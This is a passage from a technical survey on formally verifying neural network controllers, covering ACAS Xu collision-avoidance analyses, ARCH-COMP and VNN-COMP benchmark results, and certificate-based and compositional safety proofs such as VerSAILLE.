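| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Intruder very near, coming from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
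| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Checking property 8 exposed a real defect. The property covers encounters in which the intruder is behind the ownship and to its right, both fly in nearly the same direction, and they will lose vertical separation in about 100 s. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network chose neither of the two permitted advisories. The network disagreed with the lookup table on that input. The discrepancy had also appeared in simulations, and Katz and colleagues say that retraining will address it.

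The 35 failures of property 2 had no such consequence. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues criticise property 1 as well, because the threshold of 1,500 is an artefact of how the designers scaled the scores. They would rather require the network to output "clear of conflict".

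In property 3, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 ft ahead and flying almost straight at the ownship, with both aircraft at 960 ft/s or more. They close at over 1,900 ft/s, so less than a second remains. All 42 networks correctly advise a turn, but even a strong turn moves the ownship only about 22 ft sideways in that time. A near mid-air collision means a separation of less than 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically, so if the aircraft are at the same altitude, one will occur whatever the network advises. Property 5 concerns an intruder 250 to 400 ft away at the same altitude, which is already a near mid-air collision.

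Reluplex took about ten days of computing time to answer its queries, and another five queries timed out. The best tools in the 2026 competition solved such queries in under two minutes each. The competition rules described by Ladner and colleagues allow a tool at most six hours for a whole benchmark. Part of the speedup comes from GPUs and faster machines rather than better algorithms.

### Proofs of safety in the closed loop

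In 2019 Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, who had helped develop the ACAS Xu networks, analysed a simpler related system called HorizontalCAS. This account of their paper relies on Bak and Tran's *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). HorizontalCAS had fewer networks, half as many neurons per layer, and fixed speeds of 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder. Julian and Kochenderfer divided the state space into cells, as described earlier, and obtained a safety guarantee using 74 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. The method can also allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and a pilot's delay.

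Clavière and colleagues criticise this analysis for checking only separate instants. Two aircraft that meet head-on at these speeds close at 385 ft/s, so with one check per second, the analysis could miss only encounters in which they pass between about 460 and 500 ft apart. That range is small here but widens quickly with speed.

Clavière and colleagues also analyzed the time between readings. They used five of the original 45 networks, the ones for two aircraft at the same altitude. The ownship flies at 700 ft/s, and the intruder flies in a straight line at 600 ft/s. The ownship detects the intruder from 8,000 ft away, the controller runs once per second, and the analysis covers 20 s. They count it as a collision if the intruder comes within 500 ft of the ownship.

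They divided the initial states into 198,764 boxes, each covering an 80 ft arc of the detection circle and 0.01 radians of heading. If the proof failed for a box, they halved it in position and heading, up to twice. After about 12 days on a 24-core machine, they had proved the loop safe for 90.3% of the initial states, with the rest undecided. Where the intruder approached from the front left or front right, they had proved it safe for only about 75%.

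Some states may be undecided only because the method keeps at most five boxes per reading and merges the closest ones that share an advisory, to limit computation. But a proof for all the initial states was impossible. If the intruder comes exactly head-on, the aircraft meet after about 6.2 s, and the first advisory takes effect only after 1 s. Even if the aircraft turns strongly from then on, they pass about 485 ft apart. No controller restricted to these five advisories could do better, so the problem in this case is the detection range, not the networks.

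Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used the same five networks in a benchmark of ten encounters. In most of them, the aircraft are on a collision course unless the ownship turns. The encounters include a head-on approach, two tail chases, and intruders closing in from either side. In each encounter, the speeds are fixed, but the ownship's initial position varies by up to 5,000 ft sideways and 200 ft lengthwise. The controller runs every 2 s instead of every second.

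Two tools, NNV and nnenum, proved the ownship safe in all ten encounters. nnenum took 172 seconds on average and NNV took 39 hours. Much of nnenum's speed comes from a linear model of the aircraft's motion that it fits to simulations. The paper gives no bound on this model's error, so nnenum's proofs are less rigorous than NNV's.

The tools also simulated different flight paths in two encounters. When an intruder approached from behind, the paths differed sideways by an average of 243 ft. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suspect that small differences between the solvers or the aircraft models were the cause. Near a boundary between two advisories, a tiny difference can change the advisory and therefore the rest of the flight. The ownship stayed safe in both versions, but in an encounter with less room to spare, the tools might have produced opposite safety results.

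### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran allowed much more to vary. They used all 45 networks and covered ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 ft/s, intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200 ft/s, and encounters both at the same altitude and with changing vertical separation. The aircraft start more than 60,760 ft (ten nautical miles) apart, just outside the controller's range.

Their method makes the problem finite by rounding. Before a network runs, the controller rounds the relative position to a grid of, for example, 500 ft, the speeds to 100 ft/s and the heading to 1.5 degrees. All the states in a grid cell then get the same advisory, so it is enough to run the network once per cell. The analysis goes backwards:

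1. It divides the collision states into small sets, 1,267,200 of them at this resolution.
2. For each set, it calculates where the aircraft were one second earlier. With a fixed turn rate this calculation is exact.
3. It runs the networks on the rounded earlier states and keeps only the states in which they issue the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. It repeats this until no states are left, which rules out that collision, or until the aircraft are out of range of each other, which gives a complete path to a collision.

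The second outcome proves only that the controller with rounding is unsafe. Bak and Tran therefore replay the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the collision disappears, they use a finer grid and try again.

The first collisions usually appeared within a minute, and they also occurred with the original networks. Bak and Tran describe four encounters in detail:

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | What happened | Final distance (ft) |
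|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The ownship turned as soon as the intruder was in range but was too slow to get clear | 309 |
| 114 | 1,100 | The ownship was already clear of the intruder's path and turned back into it | 254 |
| 964 | 1,198 | The ownship kept turning right during the last few seconds | 498.5 |
| 111 | 390 | The advisory changed from "weak left" to "strong right" before the collision | under 500 |

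The collision at 114 ft/s is the most worrying. Given the starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would have passed more than 4,000 ft apart if the ownship had kept flying straight, so the networks caused this collision. By contrast, the one at 964 ft/s is inside the limit by only 1.5 ft.

In the encounter with the slow intruder, the advisory changes at the same moment as the input for the intruder's direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values represent the same direction, but they are very different numbers as inputs to the network. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause of the change.

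They also proved that the controller with rounding is safe when the ownship flies at 1,000 ft/s or faster, which took 32 minutes, and at Julian and Kochenderfer's fixed speeds, which took one minute. These proofs apply only if the aircraft uses the rounding, and they check for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft meeting head-on, each flying at 1,200 ft/s, cross the 1,000 ft danger zone in 0.42 s, so the checks could miss a collision. This limitation doesn't affect the four collisions, because checking at separate instants can't produce false ones.

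The closed-loop results are compatible because they cover different encounters:

| Analysis | Networks | Speeds (ft/s): ownship, intruder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer | HorizontalCAS | 200, 185 | Safe at the instants checked |
| Clavière and colleagues | 5 of 45 | 700, 600 | Safe from 90.3% of initial states, rest undecided |
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | 5 of 45 | Ten fixed pairs | Safe in all ten encounters |
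| Bak and Tran | All 45 | 100–1,200, 0–1,200 | Collisions |

### Why the ten properties did not rule out the collisions

The collisions do not contradict any of the component-level proofs. In the three encounters with an intruder faster than 1,000 ft/s, none of the ten properties that Reluplex checked applies to any state the aircraft enter. Property 3, for example, requires an ownship speed of at least 980 ft/s.

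Katz and colleagues chose properties to show that the networks give no unnecessary turn advisories, give consistent advisories within a region, and don't advise strong turns long before a loss of vertical separation. A network that always gave "clear of conflict" a score of 0 and every other advisory a higher score would satisfy six of the ten properties (1, 2, 6, 7, 8 and 10), but it would never prevent a collision. Katz and colleagues left collision avoidance to future work and suggested combining Reluplex with an existing analysis of which states are safe for a table-based controller.

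A sound method checked a well-chosen list of plausible properties on the right networks, yet those properties still allowed a controller that turns an aircraft into another one's path. This does not show that a component-level proof failed at its task. The component-level work also covered parts of the controller that most of the closed-loop work did not. The network that violates property 8 is for aircraft with 100 s of vertical separation left, and the closed-loop analyses with five networks never run it.

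### Would real aircraft collide, and would the tables do better?

Most of Bak and Tran's assumptions favour the controller. They assume that its sensors are perfect, that the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and that the intruder flies straight at constant speed. Sensor noise or a slow pilot therefore can't explain the collisions.

The assumption about the intruder is less one-sided, because a real intruder might have its own avoidance system and turn away, or it might turn the wrong way. Bak and Tran point out that a faster intruder manoeuvring with hostile intent can defeat any such system, so a proof of collision avoidance must assume some limit on what the intruder does. Some of the encounters are also unusual, since slow unmanned aircraft rarely share an altitude for a minute with an intruder approaching at close to the speed of sound.

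Bak and Tran used random simulation to estimate how rare the collisions are under the same assumptions. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude, with speeds and directions spread evenly over the whole range. On average, 17 encounters per batch ended in a collision, or about one in 88,000. With a changing vertical separation, the average was 0.07 per batch. In the equal-altitude collisions, the ownship's mean speed was 133 ft/s and the intruder's was 998 ft/s. None of these simulations produced a collision with an intruder slower than 927 ft/s, although the backward analysis found one at 390 ft/s. The rates are a poor guide to collision risk in real traffic, where speeds and directions are not evenly spread.

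None of these studies tested the original lookup tables in the same encounters. The title of Bak and Tran's paper attributes the failures to the compression into networks, but their experiments can't show whether the cause is the compression or the policy that the networks imitate. If the tables also give no advisory beyond 60,760 ft, the ownship at 140 ft/s might be too slow with them as well. The jump at 180 degrees could be a fault of the networks alone. Replaying the four encounters with the tables in control would test this directly.

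## How well do closed-loop tools perform?

Most of the ACAS Xu analyses relied on methods designed for that one controller. The neural network category of ARCH-COMP tests general-purpose tools on a range of controllers and plants. Sasaki and colleagues report on the 2026 edition, in which CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach attempted 12 benchmarks. Unlike VNN-COMP, this competition awards no points and doesn't rank the tools.

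Each team submits its tool with scripts to an automated evaluation system, which Holzinger and Ladner (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*. All the tools run on the same 64-core server, so their times are roughly comparable, although some tools are written in faster programming languages than others. The teams know the benchmarks in advance and choose settings for each one. For example, JuliaReach's error tolerance ranges from a billionth to 0.5. The reported times don't include the time spent finding these settings.

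### Verdicts and times

Some benchmarks have several networks or starting conditions, so the results cover 23 problems. Between them, the tools proved the specification for 14 problems and found a violation in seven. CROWN-Reach settled all 21 of these, CORA settled 20 and JuliaReach 15, while immrax's developers reported only six results. No tool settled the remaining two problems, docking a spacecraft and balancing a pole on a cart.

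This table covers six of the benchmarks. A dash means that the developers reported no result:

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.1 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | – | Unknown |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | Unknown | Proved, 67 s | – | Proved, 825 s |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | Refuted, 5.6 s | Refuted, 1.2 s | – | Refuted, 0.4 s |
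| Navigation, standard training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | – | Unknown |
| Navigation, robust training | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 7.6 s |
| Docking | Unknown | – | – | Unknown |
| Cart-pole | Proved for a smaller initial set, 227 s | Unknown | – | – |

The quadrotor is a drone with 12 state variables, and its network must bring it to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 s. CROWN-Reach took about 100 times as long as CORA because it cut the initial set into 1,024 pieces and spent an average of 3.4 s on each. JuliaReach could prove the property only after its developers shrank each of the six initial ranges from ±0.4 to ±0.004, which left a trillionth of the original volume.

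On the double pendulum, CORA did worse than the other two tools. It returned "unknown" for the "less robust" controller after 6 s, whereas CROWN-Reach proved the property with 225 pieces and JuliaReach with 72. The "more robust" controller fails, but its specification is stricter. It must keep both angles and both angular velocities between −1.5 and 1.5, while the "less robust" one must keep them between −1.7 and 2. Some runs start with all four values at 1.3, only 0.2 below the stricter upper limit.

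### Docking and cart-pole

In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another one and must obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer:

$$\text{speed}\ \le\ 0.2+0.002054\cdot\text{distance}.$$

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this specification, the only nonlinear one in the competition. Speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares, so the boundary of the unsafe set is curved. A tool can easily find the largest value of a linear expression over a zonotope, but here it has to bound speed and distance separately or approximate the curve. If it bounds them separately, it compares the highest speed in the set with the shortest distance, even if no single state has both.

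The curved boundary can't be the whole explanation, because JuliaReach proved the same specification when its developers halved the range of initial velocities. The full initial set almost touches the unsafe set. At the closest starting point, a distance of 99, the speed limit is 0.403 and the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396, so an enclosure that is 2% too wide fails at the start. Halving the velocities lowers the highest initial speed to 0.198, well below the limit. CORA had the further problem that its reachable set grew out of control over the 40 s, even though the simulated runs looked stable.

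The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 s, so a 10 s run contains 500 decisions, ten times as many as in the cruise control benchmark. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this high frequency is why most tools fail. The target is also small. The cart's position and the pole's angle start within ±0.1 and must stay within ±0.001 from 8 s onwards, so a proof needs an enclosure that shrinks to a hundredth of its initial width in these two dimensions.

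CORA succeeded only after its developers reduced the initial set to 40% of its width in each of the four dimensions, or 2.6% of its volume. CROWN-Reach left undecided a problem called "Balancing", which is presumably the same benchmark.

The teams also report partial successes differently, which a count of the ticks in the tables doesn't show. CORA's cart-pole result is listed as "verified" with an asterisk, while JuliaReach's docking result is listed as "unknown", although it covers a quarter of the original volume.

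### Training a controller that is easier to verify

In the navigation benchmark, a robot starts near the point (3, 3) and has 6 s to reach a region around (0, 0). A square obstacle lies on the direct path. The organisers provide two networks to test whether training affects verification. Both have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units each.

The developers trained one network with ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights after trying out individual states. They trained the other by representing the uncertainty about each state as a set and adjusting the weights according to the network's behaviour on the whole set. This second method presumably makes the network less likely to give sharply different commands in neighbouring states. If so, nearby runs stay closer together and the tool's enclosures grow more slowly.

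The second network was easier to verify for every tool that attempted both. CORA proved the property 180 times faster for the second network than for the first, where it had to split the initial set repeatedly. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the first network and 25 for the second. JuliaReach could verify only the second. This comparison covers only two networks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks.

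For an engineer who can still retrain the controller, this may be an easier solution than improving the verifier. It might reduce performance, as happened with the image classifiers that lost accuracy when trained for larger perturbations, but Sasaki and colleagues don't compare how well the two controllers drive. immrax could extend the idea. Its entire computation is differentiable, so a training procedure can use gradients to adjust the network's weights until the closed loop has a guaranteed degree of robustness.

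### When the model changes the verdict

In the single pendulum benchmark, the pendulum starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175 radians. From 0.5 s to 1 s, the angle must stay between 0 and 1. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that it does. immrax, which assumes continuous feedback instead of a command held for 0.05 s, found a run that violates the specification.

Both verdicts can be correct, since they concern different systems. They probably differ because a held command is based on a slightly old reading. While the controller is pushing the pendulum back towards upright, an old reading shows a larger angle than the current one, so the controller pushes harder than it would with continuous feedback. That could be enough to bring the angle below 1 in time. The benchmark describes the sampled controller, so immrax's violation doesn't refute it.

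immrax's attitude control results are more puzzling. The task is to show that a rotating body, such as a satellite, doesn't enter an unsafe set within 3 s. The other three tools proved this. immrax's results table lists the specification as falsified, but the accompanying text says the developers verified it. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) contains the same contradiction, and its summary adds that immrax found counterexamples.

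Neither report describes a violating run for this benchmark, although both describe one for the pendulum. The benchmark's wording may have caused the confusion, because participants have to show that the specification "does not hold". The table entry is probably wrong, but someone would have to rerun the published code to be sure.

In VerticalCAS, the tools simplified the question themselves. The ownship begins 129 to 133 ft above the intruder and is descending towards it. At each of the next ten seconds, the aircraft must be more than 100 ft apart vertically, whichever of the permitted accelerations the pilot chooses. The tools instead fixed one rule for the pilot, who always picks either the middle acceleration or the worst one, meaning the one that brings the aircraft closest together:

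| Initial descent (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Refuted |
| 25.5 | Refuted | Refuted |
| 28.5 | Refuted | Refuted |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight verdicts, and JuliaReach agrees on the four with middle acceleration, the only ones it attempted. The networks could not have prevented the failures at the two fastest descents. An ownship that starts 129 ft above the intruder and descends at 25.5 ft/s is only 99.5 ft above it after two seconds, even if it immediately pulls up with $g/3$, the strongest acceleration in the benchmark. At 22.5 ft/s, the same manoeuvre would keep the aircraft 105 ft apart, so the violation at that speed was avoidable.

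A proof for the worst acceleration at each second doesn't cover every possible pilot either, because a different acceleration now leads to a different state, which may lead to a different advisory later. So the original question is still open for a descent of 19.5 ft/s. There are at most $3^{10}=59{,}049$ sequences of choices, and the tools took less than half a second for each sequence they tried, so checking them all looks feasible.

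Even a violation here would not be a near mid-air collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 s from losing horizontal separation when the ten seconds end.

Another common simplification is to replace the plant's continuous motion with discrete time steps. Akinwande and colleagues test tools on nine of the competition's benchmarks after converting them with forward Euler integration, which treats each rate of change as constant during a step. The organisers recommend this conversion, but it can change the system's behaviour. For a cart on a frictionless spring with $x''=-x$, the true oscillation never grows, but with steps of 0.1 s the amplitude of the Euler version grows by a factor of 2.7 in 20 s. A verification result for one version may therefore not hold for the other.

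### Small networks and a stable set of benchmarks

None of the controllers in the competition has more than about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. Controllers studied outside the competition are of similar size. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), for example, tests controllers with half, one and two times as many neurons as those in three of the benchmarks. Network verifiers, by contrast, have proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

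Within this range, the number of neurons is a poor predictor of difficulty. Three tools verified a small vehicle with a 500-neuron controller in 7 to 11 s each. The quadrotor's controller has only 192 neurons, but CROWN-Reach took almost an hour to verify the system and JuliaReach couldn't verify it. Much of the difficulty comes from the plant, the size of the initial set and the number of decisions. CROWN-Reach's developers expect its network analysis to scale to very large networks, but no current benchmark tests whether analysis of the whole loop does too.

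In the 2021 competition, three tools attempted seven benchmarks, and each team used its own computer (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2021, *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report*). By 2024 there were five tools and 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) found that some tools had become up to ten times faster within a year.

The benchmarks have been the same since then, and progress has slowed. In 2025, returning tools verified only one more problem than the year before. In 2026, none of the 68 verdicts in the four tools' tables changed. The main improvement was that JuliaReach's time on the "less robust" double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14 after its developers reworked its Taylor model libraries.

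NNV took part in 2025 but not in 2026. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list 15 verdicts for it, all of which CORA also reached, so its absence leaves no gap in the results but removes one independent check on the other tools. NNV was usually much slower than CORA, taking 405 s on the robust navigation controller compared with CORA's 2 s.

The organisers kept the benchmarks the same to make progress easy to track. However, with 21 of 23 problems settled, the set can show little progress except in speed. A tool that could handle a controller with 10,000 neurons would get credit for solving the same problems as one that could handle 500. The lack of new verdicts is therefore weak evidence that the methods have stopped improving. Sasaki and colleagues call for larger networks, more complex plants and harder specifications.

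They would also like a standard file format. VNN-LIB can describe a query about a network, but closed-loop problems have no equivalent. The organisers distribute the plant as a MATLAB function, the network usually as an ONNX file, and the specification as plain text, which each team translates for its own tool.

Errors can remain in such text for years. The VerticalCAS description includes an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/s, which is faster than sound, so it presumably means feet per minute. Johnson and colleagues gave the same figure in 2021. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a single file that would also specify the control period and how the network connects to the plant. A tool that assumes continuous feedback could then at least detect that it is solving a different problem from the one specified.

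## Can a check on the network alone prove the whole system safe?

In a closed-loop tool, approximation errors can accumulate from one control period to the next, and the proof covers only the periods the tool has analyzed. An engineer can avoid both problems by finding a set of safe states that the loop cannot leave within one period. A loop that starts in this set is still in it when the next period begins, so checking a single period is enough to prove that the loop stays safe in every later one.

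In the halving example, loose bounds are enough to prove safety. The next state is $x+u$, a ReLU network computes $u=-0.5x$, and $x$ must stay in $[-1,1]$ forever. For any $x$ in that interval, enclosing each ReLU between two parallel lines shows that the next state is between −0.75 and 0.75. These bounds are looser than the true limits of ±0.5 but still inside $[-1,1]$, so a state that starts in the interval never leaves it. A tool that keeps only the range of $u$, and not how $u$ depends on $x$, gets bounds of ±1.5, which are too loose to prove safety.

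### Invariants, barriers and Lyapunov functions

Let $F(x)$ be the state one control period after $x$ when the network chooses the command. A set $S$ is an inductive invariant that proves safety if

$$I\subseteq S,\qquad x\in S\Rightarrow F(x)\in S,\qquad S\cap E=\emptyset,$$

where $I$ contains the initial states and $E$ the unsafe ones, as before. For a plant that moves continuously, the motion between readings must also stay out of $E$. Only the middle condition involves the network.

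A barrier certificate describes $S$ by a function $h$ that is at least zero on $S$ and negative elsewhere. Let the plant obey $x'=f(x,u)$ and suppose that the network $N$ adjusts the command continuously. In the form that Li and colleagues use, the condition is

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x,N(x))\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x)\qquad\text{whenever } h(x)\ge 0,$$

for some $\alpha>0$. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes as the plant moves. Deep inside $S$, $h$ may fall, but the permitted rate shrinks towards the boundary, where $h$ may not fall at all. For the plant $x'=u$ with $u=-x$ and $h=1-x^2$, the left side is $2x^2$, which is never negative, so $x$ stays in $[-1,1]$. This condition is not sufficient if the controller holds its command for a period, because the state moves on while the command stays the same.

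A Lyapunov function $V$ proves that the state converges to a target $x^*$. It is zero at $x^*$ and positive everywhere else, and it must shrink by a fixed proportion $\kappa$ in every period:

$$V(F(x))\ \le\ (1-\kappa)\,V(x).$$

In the halving example, $V(x)=|x|$ satisfies this condition with $\kappa=0.5$. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ from an earlier section computes $V$ exactly, so a certificate can itself be a neural network.

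### From a certificate to a query

A network verifier needs a function to bound and a box of inputs. α,β-CROWN can bound more than neural networks, so Li and colleagues combine the plant's equations, the controller and the certificate into a single computation, which outputs, for example, $V(F(x))-(1-\kappa)V(x)$. For a barrier certificate, the tool also needs the gradient of $h$, so it adds the chain-rule steps to the computation.

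The box is more awkward. Lyapunov's condition usually holds only near the target, in a set $V(x)<\rho$ that in two dimensions is typically some kind of oval. The corners of a surrounding box may contain states from which the loop diverges, so a check of the whole box can fail although the certificate is valid. Li and colleagues therefore ask the verifier to prove, for every $x$ in a box $B$,

$$V(x)\ge\rho\quad\text{or}\quad\big(V(F(x))\le(1-\kappa)V(x)\ \text{ and }\ F(x)\in B\big).$$

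States outside the oval satisfy the first part, so they don't have to satisfy anything else. The condition $F(x)\in B$ prevents the state from jumping out of the box, because the verifier has checked nothing outside it.

Close to the target, both sides of Lyapunov's inequality approach zero, and even a very small approximation error prevents a proof. In one of their code examples, Li and colleagues allow a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ with $\kappa=0.1$, which gives a slightly weaker result. If $V$ at the next step is below $0.9V+10^{-6}$, it eventually falls to about $10^{-5}$, but the proof doesn't cover what happens below that. For continuous-time systems, they leave out a small region around the target and prove that every run from the larger set enters that region.

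The method can also allow for disturbances. Suppose a disturbance $w$ with $|w|\le 0.1$ is added to the halving loop at each step, so the next state is $0.5x+w$. Then $|x|$ may not shrink, but if $|x|\le 0.2$, the next state also satisfies this bound. The interval $[-0.2, 0.2]$ is therefore invariant for any sequence of disturbances.

### Training a certificate

Someone still has to find $V$ or $h$. One approach is to train it as a network, often together with the controller, by penalising violations of the certificate's conditions at sampled states. A verifier then checks the conditions everywhere in the region. If it finds a counterexample, the developer adds that state to the training data, trains again and repeats the check. This process, called counterexample-guided synthesis, may never succeed. If it does, the final check proves that the conditions hold throughout the region, regardless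 of how the certificate was trained. Certified training, the other approach that Li and colleagues cover, puts the verifier's bounds directly into the training objective, which works because the bounds are differentiable.

Even if the verifier refutes one certificate, the control loop may still be safe, and another certificate may prove this for the same controller.

VNN-COMP has two benchmarks of this kind. Ladner and colleagues describe cersyve as a set of safety certificates for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each file contains the plant's dynamics, the controller and the certificate, and the verifier must check two inequalities over the whole bounded state space. One means that states inside the certificate's set obey the safety constraint, and the other means that the loop does not leave the set.

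In 2026 the competition ran 12 cersyve queries. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all of them, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six, while PyRAT and CORA each missed one proof. The benchmark has two certificates for each task, one from after preliminary training and one from after fine-tuning. The even split between proofs and counterexamples would fit with fine-tuning repairing the certificates, but the published totals don't show which result belongs to which certificate.

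The other benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, concerns the drone controller mentioned earlier as small but hard to verify. Its 80 queries ask whether a Lyapunov function decreases in randomly chosen rings $c_1<V(x)<c_2$:

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Solved, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 | 100% |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 | 100% |
| NNV | 0 | 9 | 11.2% |
| PyRAT | 0 | 8 | 10.0% |

The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, which may suit its own tool particularly well. The drone's dynamics in these files are also a ReLU network, which the team trained to imitate a drone moving in a vertical plane. The 68 proofs therefore apply to the imitation, and extending them to the original equations would require a bound on the difference between the two.

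### Splitting the proof at the command

These benchmarks give the verifier everything in one file. The alternative is a compositional proof, which splits the middle condition of an inductive invariant in two. An engineer chooses a contract $C$, a relation that says which commands $u$ are acceptable in which states $x$, and proves

$$x\in S\ \Rightarrow\ (x,N(x))\in C,$$

$$x\in S\ \text{ and }\ (x,u)\in C\ \Rightarrow\ \text{the next state is in } S.$$

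A network verifier can check the first statement because it doesn't involve the plant. Tools for ordinary hybrid systems can prove the second, which doesn't involve the network. Together the two statements imply that $S$ is invariant. In the halving example, $C$ could be the condition $-1\le x+u\le 1$.

The earlier rule for the braking car is a contract of this kind. Its brakes achieve 8 m/s² and respond at once, $g$ is the gap to a stationary obstacle and $v$ is the car's speed. $S$ contains the states in which the car can still stop, $g\ge v^2/16$. Braking keeps the car in $S$, because both sides of this inequality fall at the same rate. Coasting for one period shortens the gap by $vT$ and leaves $v$ unchanged, so in $S$ the network may coast only if

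$$g\ \ge\ \frac{v^2}{16}+vT.$$

At 30 m/s the limit is 59.25 m for $T=0.1$ s and 62.25 m for $T=0.2$ s, so network B, which starts braking at 60 m, passed with the shorter period and failed with the longer one. Network B also fails to brake at gaps below 20 m when the speed is above 25 m/s, but this doesn't affect the result because those states are outside $S$.

Most network verifiers accept only linear constraints, and $v^2$ is not linear. For B, two straight lines are enough. Up to 30 m/s, $v^2/16$ is never below $3.75v-56.25$ and never above $1.875v$. With $T=0.1$ s, it is therefore sufficient to prove

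$$3.75v-56.25\ \le\ g\ \le\ 1.975v\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\text{brake}.$$

B passes because the upper limit is at most 59.25 m and the lower limit is at least 37.5 m whenever B's fault could matter. If the tool replaced the lower limit with the cruder bound $g\ge 0$, it would report a false counterexample, such as a gap of 15 m at 28 m/s.

The upper line is also too strict at lower speeds. At 15 m/s the true contract requires braking below 15.6 m, while the linear version requires it below 29.6 m. A network that starts braking at 20 m at this speed is safe but fails the linear check. The tool then has to divide the speeds into smaller ranges and use closer lines in each.

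### VerSAILLE

Teuber and colleagues turned this way of working into a general method, VerSAILLE. It begins with a control envelope, a description of all the actions that any safe controller may take in each state. In their cruise control example, the car may always brake fully, it may keep its speed if a condition holds, and it may choose any other acceleration if a stricter condition holds. With a braking rate of 8 m/s² and a stationary car ahead, the condition for keeping the speed is the braking contract above, except that it demands slightly more than equality. The method has four steps:

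1. Someone proves in KeYmaera X that every controller that stays within the envelope is safe for unlimited time. The proof may also come from earlier literature.
2. A procedure called ModelPlex derives a formula from the envelope. The formula relates the current state to the chosen action and is true exactly when the envelope permits that action.
3. A network verifier searches for a state in the invariant where the network's action makes the formula false.
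4. If no such state exists, the network inherits the safety proof.

To justify the last step, Teuber and colleagues write the network as a program in KeYmaera X's logic that behaves identically. The third step shows that, from any state in the invariant, this program does only what the envelope permits. Every run of the loop with the network is therefore also a run of the loop with the envelope, and KeYmaera X has already proved all runs with the envelope safe. This argument doesn't require anyone to enter the network's weights into the theorem prover.

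The resulting formulas contain polynomials and many nested cases, so Teuber and colleagues also built a method called Mosaic. It bounds each polynomial above and below with linear pieces and divides the inputs into regions, so the verifier examines each region only once. For one aircraft network, writing out every combination of cases could have produced 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic needed about 19,000.

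Mosaic also rules out false counterexamples. When the linear query finds a violation, Mosaic takes the region of inputs that activate the same units as the counterexample. The network is linear in that region, so the solver Z3 can check the original polynomial condition there without handling the rest of the network. This makes the method complete for ReLU networks as well as sound.

### What the experiments found

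Teuber and colleagues implemented the method in a tool, N3V, and tried it on three systems. For cruise control, they trained one network with two layers of 64 ReLU units and another with four such layers. Each analysis took between 47 and 300 seconds, depending on the network and on how finely N3V approximated the polynomials. The larger network chose unsafe actions on about 3% of the inputs, and some of those actions led to crashes in simulation.

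They then retrained this network, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions where N3V had found violations. After two rounds, N3V proved the network safe except when the gap was below 0.08 and the relative speed was small. An emergency brake could cover those cases. The physical setting is not very realistic, because the assumed braking rate is 100, which in metres and seconds would be about ten times gravitational acceleration.

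The second system is a vertical collision avoidance controller, similar in purpose to the VerticalCAS benchmark. Its networks have six hidden layers of 45 neurons. For the envelope, Teuber and colleagues used an existing proof about which vertical manoeuvres avoid a collision. N3V checked eight networks, one for each previous advisory that tells the pilot to do something, against intruders in level flight:

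| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Regions with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Proved | 0.35 | – |
| Do not descend | Proved | 0.28 | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Refuted | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Refuted | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Refuted | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Refuted | 4.89 | 11,323 |
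| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Refuted | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Refuted | 4.45 | 7,846 |

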